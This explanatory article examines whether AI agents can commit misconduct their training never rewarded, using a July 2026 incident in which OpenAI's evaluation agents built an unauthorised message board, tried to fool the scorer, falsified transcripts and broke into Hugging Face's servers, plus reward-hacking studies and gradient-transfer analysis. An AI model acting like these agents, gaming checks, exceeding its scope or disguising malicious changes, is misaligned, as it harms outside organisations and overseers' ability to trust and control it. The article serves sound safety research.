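# Whether AI agents can misbehave in ways their training never rewarded

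## How reward shapes an agent, and what counts as never rewarded

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so it can carry out a task over many steps. Developers train agents partly by reward. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Agents learn habits this way that help with many tasks, such as persisting, working around obstacles and cooperating with other agents. Researchers disagree about whether these habits can lead an agent into misconduct that its training never rewarded. The dispute became public in the summer of 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

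### From human text to scored tasks

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and adjust the weights to reduce its prediction errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue a legal brief or a story about a burglary because its training text contained many examples of both.

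Post-training turns the base model into a usable product. Some of it is further imitation, now of chosen examples. The rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it to make highly scored behaviour more likely. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, developers call this RL with verifiable rewards. A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. During a run, the model usually writes out its reasoning before it acts. Investigators later get much of their evidence from this text, which is called the chain of thought.

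A little arithmetic shows what the score acts on. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, used a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization in one stage of their work on a small open model. Under this method the model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, receives an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − the group's mean score) / (the standard deviation of the group's scores)

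Training raises the probability of the steps in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for steps in attempts with a negative one. Suppose one of four attempts passes (score 1) and three fail (score 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if the passing attempt included a search through unrelated folders, that search becomes more likely along with the line of code that solved the problem. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. On an impossible task with pass-or-fail scoring, the weights can therefore change only if an attempt cheats successfully.

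This process produces general strategies that no one asked for. A strategy here is a way of proceeding, such as probing the environment or seeking help, that can lead to many different acts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models under RL with verifiable rewards "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Training rewards right answers, and the strategies develop because they produce them.

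An evaluation looks much like training to the agent, with a task, some tools and a score at the end. But the developer only records the score and doesn't update the weights, so an evaluation doesn't reinforce any behavior. The two are easy to confuse. Even the programmer Simon Willison, commenting on a timeline of the OpenAI incident, asked whether "training run" meant an evaluation (Willison, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face took place during evaluations.

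An agent may keep trying for a high score even when the score can no longer change it. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, offered an explanation in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode. She said that an AI that tried only when it believed it was in training would sit idle when customers used it, so its developer would train again until it had a model that kept trying. Developers want habits to outlast training, but they have much less control over which ones do.

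### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that converts dates from one calendar to another, and scores the result with twenty tests. The agent can write the conversion. It can also copy the expected answers from the test file and have the function return them, or edit the test file so that every test passes. All three methods pass all twenty tests, but only the real conversion works on other dates.

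Coding agents do this in practice. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that leaves such openings, found explicit reward hacking by two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported that some models changed the tests or the scoring code, and others accessed the stored answer that the scorer used to check their work.

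A hack during an evaluation spoils the measurement, and a hack during training also changes the agent's weights. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a training run in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the environment where the original was stored, copied the original into its submission, and received a positive reward. Copying the answer was therefore directly rewarded, meaning that it occurred in training and became more likely because the run scored well.

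Hacks of this kind often begin by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models found some exploits by chance, were rewarded, and then used them more and more. It also describes set-ups in which the scoring rewarded cheating from the start. In both cases, an act has to happen once before a score can reinforce it. The first instance of any misconduct is therefore trivially unrewarded, so a claim that some misconduct was "never rewarded" is interesting only if it means more than that.

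### One private file, three claims

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to finish a budget summary that is missing one figure. The agent searches the company's shared drive and finds a private folder that a colleague left unlocked. It completes the summary with a figure from the colleague's personal notes, which nobody gave it permission to read. Saying that training never rewarded this could mean that training never rewarded the exact act, the kind of act, or the strategy behind it.

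As a claim about the exact act, it means that no training run contained this agent opening these notes. That is almost certainly true, since the colleague and the folder were not part of training. The same is true of nearly everything an agent does after training, good or bad, because new tasks differ from old ones in their details. Cotra made this kind of claim about the Hugging Face attack when she told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the whole plan could not possibly have been reinforced directly in training". She said in the same answer that OpenAI's findings showed that some of the component behaviours had been reinforced.

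A stronger claim is about the kind of act, that no training run contained an agent reading private material without permission. Whether this is true depends on how broadly the kind is defined. A search of the training runs may well find no agent "reading someone's personal notes", but if the kind is "reading a file that the agent had reason to think was off limits", it includes every coding run in which an agent opened the hidden test answers. Both descriptions fit what the agent did. The more useful one for prediction is whichever matches how the model itself groups situations, and a list of past runs does not show that directly.

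Khursheed and colleagues trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They then gave it other coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution could not pass. On one set of these tasks, the model's rate of hacking rose from 3% to 38%. The model had not trained on these tasks, so it had never been rewarded for those exact acts, though it had been rewarded for acts of the same kind.

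The strongest claim concerns the strategy. In the budget case, the strategy might be to search everything within reach for what is missing and use what turns up, without stopping to ask. Training could have rewarded that many times in runs with no private file and no victim. OpenAI's technical report describes a similar case. An agent in training had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular time stamp, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and discovered that its browser ran with root privileges (unrestricted control of the machine). It used them to take over the relevant process and change the time, and it received a positive reward.

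If training contained runs like that one, the claim "we never rewarded it for reading private files" can be true of the specific act, debatable for that kind of act, and false for the strategy behind it. A developer could make the claim in good faith and still have trained the agent to behave this way.

The strategy reading also has a weakness. If the rewarded strategy is described loosely enough, such as "doing whatever finishes the task", it covers every act an agent performs and explains nothing. The reading is useful only when the strategy is narrow enough to give a prediction that could fail. Here it would predict that agents rewarded for probing their environment open more private files than agents with the same amount of training on tasks where probing was never rewarded.

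The fact that a behaviour occurred during training does not settle any of these claims either. An agent may have tried a trick many times, failed, scored badly and so tried it less often. To show that reward taught the behaviour, one needs to know how it was scored as well as that it occurred.

### Transfer, faulty reward and imitation

Transfer occurs when an agent learns a behaviour, or a strategy behind it, in one setting and uses it in another. Misconduct that looks like transfer can have a different cause, and the remedy depends on the cause.

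One alternative is a badly chosen reward that directly reinforces the misconduct. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example, a boat-racing game in which the agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. The game's points rewarded this behavior directly, so the agent had not carried it over from elsewhere, and better scoring would have fixed it. The budget agent would be a case of faulty reward if its training had included office tasks in which private folders were left open and the score depended only on whether the summary was complete.

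Transfer can go wrong even when the reward is correct. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) trained an agent at Google DeepMind to visit coloured spheres in a set order. During training, the agent shared its world with an expert that always took the correct order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. Training had never rewarded the wrong order, but it had rewarded following the expert, because the expert's order was always correct. The environment was a toy one, and what a person might call misconduct was a blunder, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but is very little evidence of how common it is in large models. Shah and colleagues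 called for work on how likely it is in practice.

A model can misbehave by imitating the text it was trained on, without ever being rewarded for it. Human writing includes many people who read someone else's letters, and a model trained on it may open the private notes because that is how such stories tend to go. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects a system's propensities as well as its abilities. Cotra attributes the ideas that OpenAI's agents used among themselves, such as "sacrifice" and "the collective", to pretraining, and their drive to pursue goals to RL.

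A practical way to tell whether a behavior comes from imitation or reward is to measure the same model before and after RL. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Neither imitation nor a reward for flattery can explain the 22.5-point increase, so transfer from the coding tasks is the natural explanation. The original 36.2% is harder to attribute because any earlier post-training would have contributed to it along with the human text.

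A single behaviour can also have different causes at different times. OpenAI found that some agents in training had left messages for each other through channels not provided for that purpose. It believes the behaviour began as generalization from training with an authorised collaboration tool, where working with other agents helped them earn reward, and says that training then reinforced it. On that account, the first messages were transfer and the later ones were directly rewarded, so whether the behaviour counts as never rewarded depends on which stage is meant.

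### What each view expects in the training record

Cases like the July attack have four competing explanations. Each implies something about the training record, which consists of the stored runs with their actions, chains of thought and scores.

According to the transfer view, agents learn general strategies from reward and can apply them in new settings to commit misconduct that training never rewarded. If this is right, the training record should contain a lot of persistence, probing and help-seeking that scored well, much of it harmless, and few or no examples of the later misconduct.

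Others hold that training had already rewarded the misconduct and that the agents repeated it on a larger scale. They would expect the training record to show the same kinds of acts, such as break-outs, stolen answers and forbidden messages, earning good scores and becoming more frequent as training went on.

The character view is that rewarding an agent for cheating changes its general dispositions, so that it behaves worse even where the cheating strategy doesn't help. For this to happen, training must have rewarded some cheating, though perhaps only a narrow kind. Strong evidence for this view would be an agent lying or acting harmfully in tests after training, when none of the rewarded runs contained similar behavior.

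The remaining view attributes the misconduct mainly to unusual conditions, such as impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents, and holds that the agents ordinarily behave acceptably. If this is right, their record should be unremarkable, with serious misconduct rare and concentrated in runs that share those conditions. OpenAI leans this way when its technical report calls the attack "an outlier scenario", but the same report also documents rewarded cheating, so the views can overlap.

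Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack on OpenAI's premises for METR and the research group Redwood Research, but they concentrated on the week of July 7 to 13 and did not cover the earlier incidents from training. So public knowledge of how those agents were trained comes mainly from OpenAI's own account, which the company put together after the attack by searching old runs for the behaviour it now knew to look for.

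## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI restarted cybersecurity evaluations that it had paused after agents broke into one of its internal services. Over the next six days, about 1,200 of the agents being evaluated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. The main accounts of that week are OpenAI's reports and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt.

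### The test and the message board

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a target program and names a flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. Under the instructions, an agent that got in any other way would fail.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model (the internal model), which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure the models' full capabilities.

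Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40% of the targets, the named flaw can't give an attacker a way in. This was unintentional, and the agents had no warning of it.

The agents could reach one shared service, Artifactory, which they used to install software packages. OpenAI had rebuilt it on July 6, erasing an earlier message board that agents had made there. Late on July 8, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the target program discarded the output that the flaw affected. The agent had noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that many other agents were using the same copy of the service. It created a folder whose name was a request for help.

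Other agents found the folder and replied with folders of their own. One wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

### What the agents believed about the scorer

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that agents on the board could work out the flags from public information about the test. Another later extracted the real flag from its own target and confirmed that it matched the one worked out from public information. From then on, agents on the board could produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and passed, since OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag.

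The agents didn't know this. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the named flaw. They inferred that a model would read the transcript of each run (the record of its reasoning and actions), find the first place where the flag appeared, and fail any agent that had obtained it improperly. An agent that had already seen its computed flag called itself "poisoned", because even a convincing break-in would now come after the flag's first appearance in the transcript. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

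Because of this mistaken belief, the agents tried three ways to make the answer they already had look honestly earned: replacing the target with an easier version that the named flaw could break, altering the record of their own actions, and interfering with the scoring process. By July 10, most messages on the board were about one of these methods.

Agents built easier versions of many targets but, as far as METR could see, never got the test to use them. One agent left a script running after it submitted its work, and the script sent the board the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Other agents learned to make a transcript show false results for some commands. The investigators found these false results in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, and every case they found was a small trial.

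The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents wanted to look in the site's private datasets for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag their reasons for joining, allowing more than one per agent.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
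| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A task solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis tagged the scorer as the main target for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records of other runs for about 30, but the investigators did not have time to check the tags in detail. OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler motive, that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The scorer explanation fits better with what the agents already had, since most of them held the correct flag, according to OpenAI's summary of the incident. Many were also confident that their tasks had no solution to find. But the two motives are hard to separate,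 because a record of a successful run would contain a solution and might also reveal how the scorer had judged it.

Some agents had no definite plan. One, which became a main coordinator of the attack, reasoned that even if all the earlier runs had failed, their "logs could have novel exploration".

OpenAI says the attack brought the agents "no improvement on evaluation score". Any explanation therefore has to start from what they expected to gain, or from habits they already had.

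### From exposed logins to Hugging Face's servers

On July 9, agents took over a program that a customer was running on the machines of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it to reach the internet. The next morning, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

Early on July 11, the same agent uploaded a dataset designed to make a Hugging Face server disclose its own files, including credentials. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped other work to join. At about 16:00 UTC, an agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. OpenAI found that the agents had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data.

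METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% joined the attack, though some may have taken part only briefly.

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own on July 20, while investigating an alert about suspicious activity in its network.

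### Holds, go-aheads and vetoes

Much of the board's work went through a few coordinators. The most active in the first days was an agent that arrived on the morning of July 9 with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided it into "lanes", each with its own job.

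Agents also developed commands for managing shared resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, GO to approve a step, and VETO to block one. Nothing enforced these commands, but agents often obeyed them.

In one team, only one agent was allowed to write to a shared copy of an easier target. The copy disappeared, and that agent did not respond. A teammate with a backup asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It announced a countdown and restored the copy when no one vetoed the plan. The first agent later returned and thanked the teammate.

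The system also failed at times. One agent proposed a riskier step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Others ignored requests to pause. After some confusion over identities, 19 agents published cryptographic keys on July 13 so that others could verify their messages. But at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Approval from another agent could override an agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, writing, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent, which also had no right to authorise the intrusion, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

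A veto could also hold agents back. One agent had found access to an email account and proposed writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The vetoing agent went by the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face logins.

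### Knowing that it was out of scope

The agents wrote many times in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

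A few agents refused. One saw that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another kept using credentials it had no right to but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. The investigators concluded that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did.

There is some reason to take these statements at face value. The agents openly discussed plans to falsify their records in their reasoning, and a search for attempts to disguise that reasoning found none. The statements show that the agents could recognise the attack as unauthorised, so a failure to understand the rules would not explain the attack. The statements don't show how much that recognition affected what an agent chose to do next.

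No agent in the transcripts alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered doing so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, as though it were the proper authority.

Agents often wrote about getting around automated security checks, but the investigators found only a few weak examples of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. There were still some deceptive acts, such as when one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics.

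### The behaviours that need explaining

The attack combined at least six behaviours, which need not have the same cause:

- Agents persisted long after they had an answer. Many continued to work on Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag.
- They probed whatever they could reach. The board's founder discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory about seven hours before it asked for help, and first tested whether this could help it cheat.
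- They communicated without permission, and more than one agent had the idea. A smaller board had appeared elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours before the main one, whose founder was unaware of it.
- They cooperated with agents that had different tasks. They preferred work that also helped their own task, but METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing, and explicit trades were rare.
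- They attacked outside organisations. Besides Hugging Face and the Modal customer, they used an exposed login to store files in an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name.
- Some accepted a loss for others, by running experiments that could make their own task impossible to complete.

An explanation for one of these behaviors may not explain another. For example, training that rewarded probing would not by itself make an agent use its budget on another agent's task.

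### Limits of the two investigations

The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their work.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions and on the period from June 26 to July 13. The agreement did not cover the agents' training, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

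OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the outside report. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. It limited them to thirty word-for-word excerpts from the chains of thought, so they paraphrased some of the reasoning. It also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used, which would matter more to the question of transfer than to the sequence of events. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it valued at roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its editing decisions.

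The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They could not read these themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it described the change disguised as network diagnostics, it did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

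The figure of 700 attackers and the counts of motives depend on the model's judgement. The number of agents on the board is more certain, because a simple text search could identify them. The transcripts also cover the board well, since the investigators could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection.

That collection came only from agents that had found the board or shown signs of the intrusion, and it leaves out most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. The 90% rate of joining therefore applies only to agents that had already spent hours on the board. It does not measure how often the internal model would attack an outside company when given an ExploitGym task.

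A rerun could have helped with that, but OpenAI had deactivated the internal model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. They could not test, for instance, whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if told that the flag alone was enough to pass.

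## The view that agents carry learned strategies into new settings

With no way to rerun the July attack, explanations of it rest partly on reasoning about what training does to a model. On the transfer view, strategies that reward had taught led the agents to misconduct that it had never rewarded, much as a person can commit a first crime without having been paid for an earlier one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

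1. Reward strengthens whatever produced success.
2. In a capable model, part of what produced success is general strategy, such as probing the surroundings or looking for another route when the obvious one is closed.
3. An agent uses a general strategy wherever it seems useful, including outside training.
4. Therefore some harmful acts will appear that no reward ever reinforced.

The conclusion is modest, because a single case would make it true. People who disagree about the July attack mostly disagree about how much of large models' misconduct arises this way, which depends on how far each premise holds.

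### What reward strengthens

The premise that reward strengthens whatever produced success is roughly right. A single success also strengthens steps that contributed nothing, but over many attempts this effect tends to cancel out, because those steps appear about as often in failures as in successes. Training therefore ends up strengthening whatever made a high score more likely, whether or not the task's designers would approve of it.

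Reward can only strengthen an act that has occurred, so a model's starting habits matter too. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that RL with verifiable rewards mainly changes how often a model uses solutions it already had. If that holds for agents, many of their strategies come from human text, and reward determines which ones become habits. The finding may hold less well for models trained with RL for much longer.

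Whether a learned strategy carries into a new setting depends on how training changes the model's behavior there. A model uses the same weights for every task, so a change that makes one act more likely can also change the probability of others. A short formula approximates the size of this effect for a single small training step.

Write π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the model takes act *a* in situation *s*. Suppose it takes that act and receives the advantage *A*, positive for a score above the group's mean and negative for one below it. Training then changes the weights by

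η · *A* · ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the step size. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists, for each weight in the model, how fast the logarithm of the act's probability rises as that weight rises.

Now take another act, *a*′, in another situation, *s*′. Its log-probability has a gradient of its own, and for a small step the change in that log-probability is about equal to this gradient multiplied by the change in the weights:

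Δlog π(*a*′ | *s*′) ≈ η · *A* · ⟨∇log π(*a*′ | *s*′), ∇log π(*a* | *s*)⟩

The Δ means "change in", and the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which you get by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

When the advantage and the inner product are both positive, rewarding *a* in *s* makes *a*′ more likely in *s*′, even if the model has never tried *a*′ there. With the same positive advantage, a product of zero leaves *a*′ about as likely as before, and a negative product makes it less likely. A negative advantage reverses these effects, so a penalty for *a* also makes *a*′ less likely wherever the product is positive. When the two acts and situations are the same, the product is a sum of squares and can't be negative, which is why reward makes the rewarded act itself more likely.

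*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) already used the inner product of two examples' gradients to define whether learning one helps or harms performance on the other. Tomihari derives a version for RL on language models that adds up the effects of all the sampled answers, word by word. The formula is approximate, but its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and Tomihari considers it negligible in practice because developers use small learning rates. However, the formula covers only one training step. The gradients change as training proceeds, so nobody can predict the finished model's behavior by calculating the product once.

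### A worked example

Suppose an agent can use a workaround, such as access nobody granted it, to finish tasks in three settings. Setting A is a training task where the workaround earns reward, setting B is an office task that the developer checks closely, and setting C is a customer's computer system that the developer never tests. The numbers below are invented.

The example uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the agent uses the workaround divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of −5 mean about 0.7%. In this toy model, the log-odds in each setting are the sum of a weight shared by all three settings and a weight specific to that setting. The log-odds start at −5 in every setting.

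Reward in A raises the shared weight and A's own weight equally, because the log-odds in A depend equally on both. If training adds 3 to each, the log-odds in A rise by 6, to +1, which is a 73% chance of using the workaround. The log-odds in B and C rise only by the 3 added to the shared weight, to −2, or a 12% chance, although the agent has never tried the workaround in either setting.

The developer now notices the workaround in B and penalises it until the log-odds there are back at −5. Of this reduction of 3, 1.5 again comes from the shared weight and 1.5 from B's own weight. The log-odds in C fall only by the shared 1.5, to −3.5, which is a probability of 3%.

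| Stage | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −5 (0.7%) | −5 (0.7%) | −5 (0.7%) |
| After reward in A | +1 (73%) | −2 (12%) | −2 (12%) |
| After penalties in B | −0.5 (38%) | −5 (0.7%) | −3.5 (3%) |

In C, where training never rewarded or punished anything, the agent now uses the workaround more than four times as often as it did at the start, even though a test in B would suggest that the problem was gone. To bring C back to 0.7% through penalties in B alone, the developer would have to lower the shared weight by the full 3, which would also lower B's own weight by another 3. The chance in B would then be about 1 in 3,000. If training in A continued, reward there would also push the shared weight up again.

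Removing the reward from A would have left all three settings at 0.7%. Cotra recommended this kind of remedy on the Dwarkesh Podcast, preferring that developers remove the training tasks that encourage hacking rather than keep them and try to offset them with penalties elsewhere.

Reward in A affects C only because the two settings share a weight. The gradients for A and C both have an entry for that weight, so their inner product is positive. Without a shared weight, the product would be zero and C would have stayed at 0.7%. If some weight encouraged the workaround in A but discouraged it in C, the product could be negative, and reward in A would then have made the agent less likely to use the workaround in C. The example shows that transfer is possible, but the shared weight was an assumption. In a real model, the size of the transfer depends on how much the settings share.

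### How much real settings share

A model trained on many tasks will probably learn some strategies that it uses across them, because a strategy that works on hundreds of tasks is reinforced by each one, while a trick that works on only one task is reinforced only by that task. This is the main support for the premise that part of what reward strengthens is general, but it doesn't establish how large that part is.

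Tomihari measured one ingredient of the inner product, the similarity between the model's internal representations of different prompts and answers. On a scale where 1 means two representations point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated, the average was 0.61 in one small model and 0.66 in another. When representations are this similar, rewarding a word in one context tends to make the same word more likely in others, so some transfer is normal. But this transfer is crude, because it mostly makes a model more confident in what it already tends to write. Tomihari argues that finer distinctions between situations come from a different part of the inner product.

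The alignment between gradients is 0.5 in the worked example, but measurements across whole subject areas are smaller. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes RL on several kinds of reasoning task, using the alignment of their gradients to choose what to train on next. The method compares compressed gradients, and their alignment between subject areas was uniformly small on the same scale. Reward in one subject area therefore probably changes behaviour in another much less than the example suggests. But two settings in which the same trick works may have more in common than two subject areas do.

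Neither measurement involved misconduct, but in *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broad misconduct. They used two models that other researchers had trained to write insecure code and that had begun giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They computed gradients for those harmful answers, for the 6,000 examples of insecure code and for 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. If the formula describes what happened, the gradients for the harmful answers should align better with those for the insecure code than with those for the secure code.

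When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one lined up better 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model. Chance would give 50%, so the Qwen result is a weak signal. Both figures also come from models that had already become misaligned, so the overlap may partly result from the training it is supposed to explain. The models had also learned by imitating examples, not from reward.

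In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues took a public set of 939,343 training examples and removed the 20% whose gradients aligned most closely with those of a collection of unsafe answers. They then trained small models on the rest and attacked them with an automated method for getting models to comply with harmful requests. For comparison, they trained some models on the full set and others on the set without the 20% that an AI judge rated least safe.

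| Model | Full set | Judge's choice removed | Best-aligned examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo | 48% | 46% | 41% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded; lower is safer.*

The judge, which assessed the examples by their content, barely helped. The gradient method removed many examples that look harmless, including simple coding tasks, arithmetic word problems and records of program crashes. Removing the examples with the most overlap changed the models' behavior, which is better evidence for the mechanism than the alignment scores alone.

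It doesn't show that the overlap consists of strategies. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also used gradients to find training examples that raised or lowered misalignment when models trained on them. The researchers could not work out what made those examples influential, and the most influential ones differed from model to model. Calling the shared part "a habit of getting round obstacles" is so far an interpretation of numbers that nobody can read directly. Evidence about strategies has to come from behaviour, including experiments that have measured how far cheating learned on one kind of task spreads to others.

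### Trained reflexes and general planning

Some of what the agents did in the July attack looks like reflex to Cotra. They were very quick to start using message boards in Artifactory, a habit that OpenAI's account suggests training had reinforced. But she attributes the overall scheme to a general ability to plan, because training had never given the agents time for a project as long as the whole attack.

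She compares this with human evolution, which gave people instincts, such as enjoying the company of high-status people, and also an ability to plan. Planning was useful for many purposes in the ancestral environment, and people now use it to achieve goals that no ancestor had, such as becoming a senator or making a million dollars. Similarly, an agent could learn to plan because planning earned reward on thousands of small tasks, and then plan something that none of those tasks contained.

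The agents' choice of projects supports her account. She thinks they took their ideas from the check described in the ExploitGym paper rather than from an instinct acquired in training. She thinks that if they had read that people review the transcripts, they would quite likely have started an equally ambitious effort to fool people. This is a guess, but it illustrates how an agent can get the content of its plan from the situation and the drive behind it from training. In that case, a search of the training runs for attempts to fool a transcript reader might find nothing, even if training was responsible.

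Cotra also noticed that the agents had a broad idea of what was useful. Typical cheating a year earlier, such as editing a test file, took minutes. The July agents worked for days, and some of that work had no specific purpose. For example, they put considerable effort into getting better internet access because they reasoned that it might help the group later. If training taught agents to value access and information as useful for almost anything, the premise that they apply strategies "wherever they seem useful" implies that they will seek both in almost any setting.

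The word "seem" matters in that premise because an agent acts on what it expects. The July agents were wrong about the scorer and gained nothing from their attack. This easily fits the transfer view, since a strategy that was rewarded in training can be useless or harmful to the agent in a new setting.

She argues that developers keep only the models that still make an effort after training, because the others would be useless. This is a good reason to expect persistence and planning to transfer, but a weaker reason to expect rule-breaking to transfer, since a developer gains nothing from an agent that breaks into other companies and would reject one that it saw doing so. The argument covers rule-breaking only if it is hard to train an agent to persist without also training it to persist in what it has been forbidden to do. In the worked example, persistence and rule-breaking would have to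 share a lot of weight.

The argument has another gap, because developers also train agents to refuse harmful requests and stay within their task, and by the same reasoning those lessons should spread too. The three premises alone therefore predict unrewarded good behaviour as readily as unrewarded bad behaviour. Predicting misconduct requires a further premise, that restraint spreads less far than persistence or gives way when the two conflict. The July transcripts are some evidence for this, since the agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and most of those on the board carried on.

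### Punishing only detected misconduct

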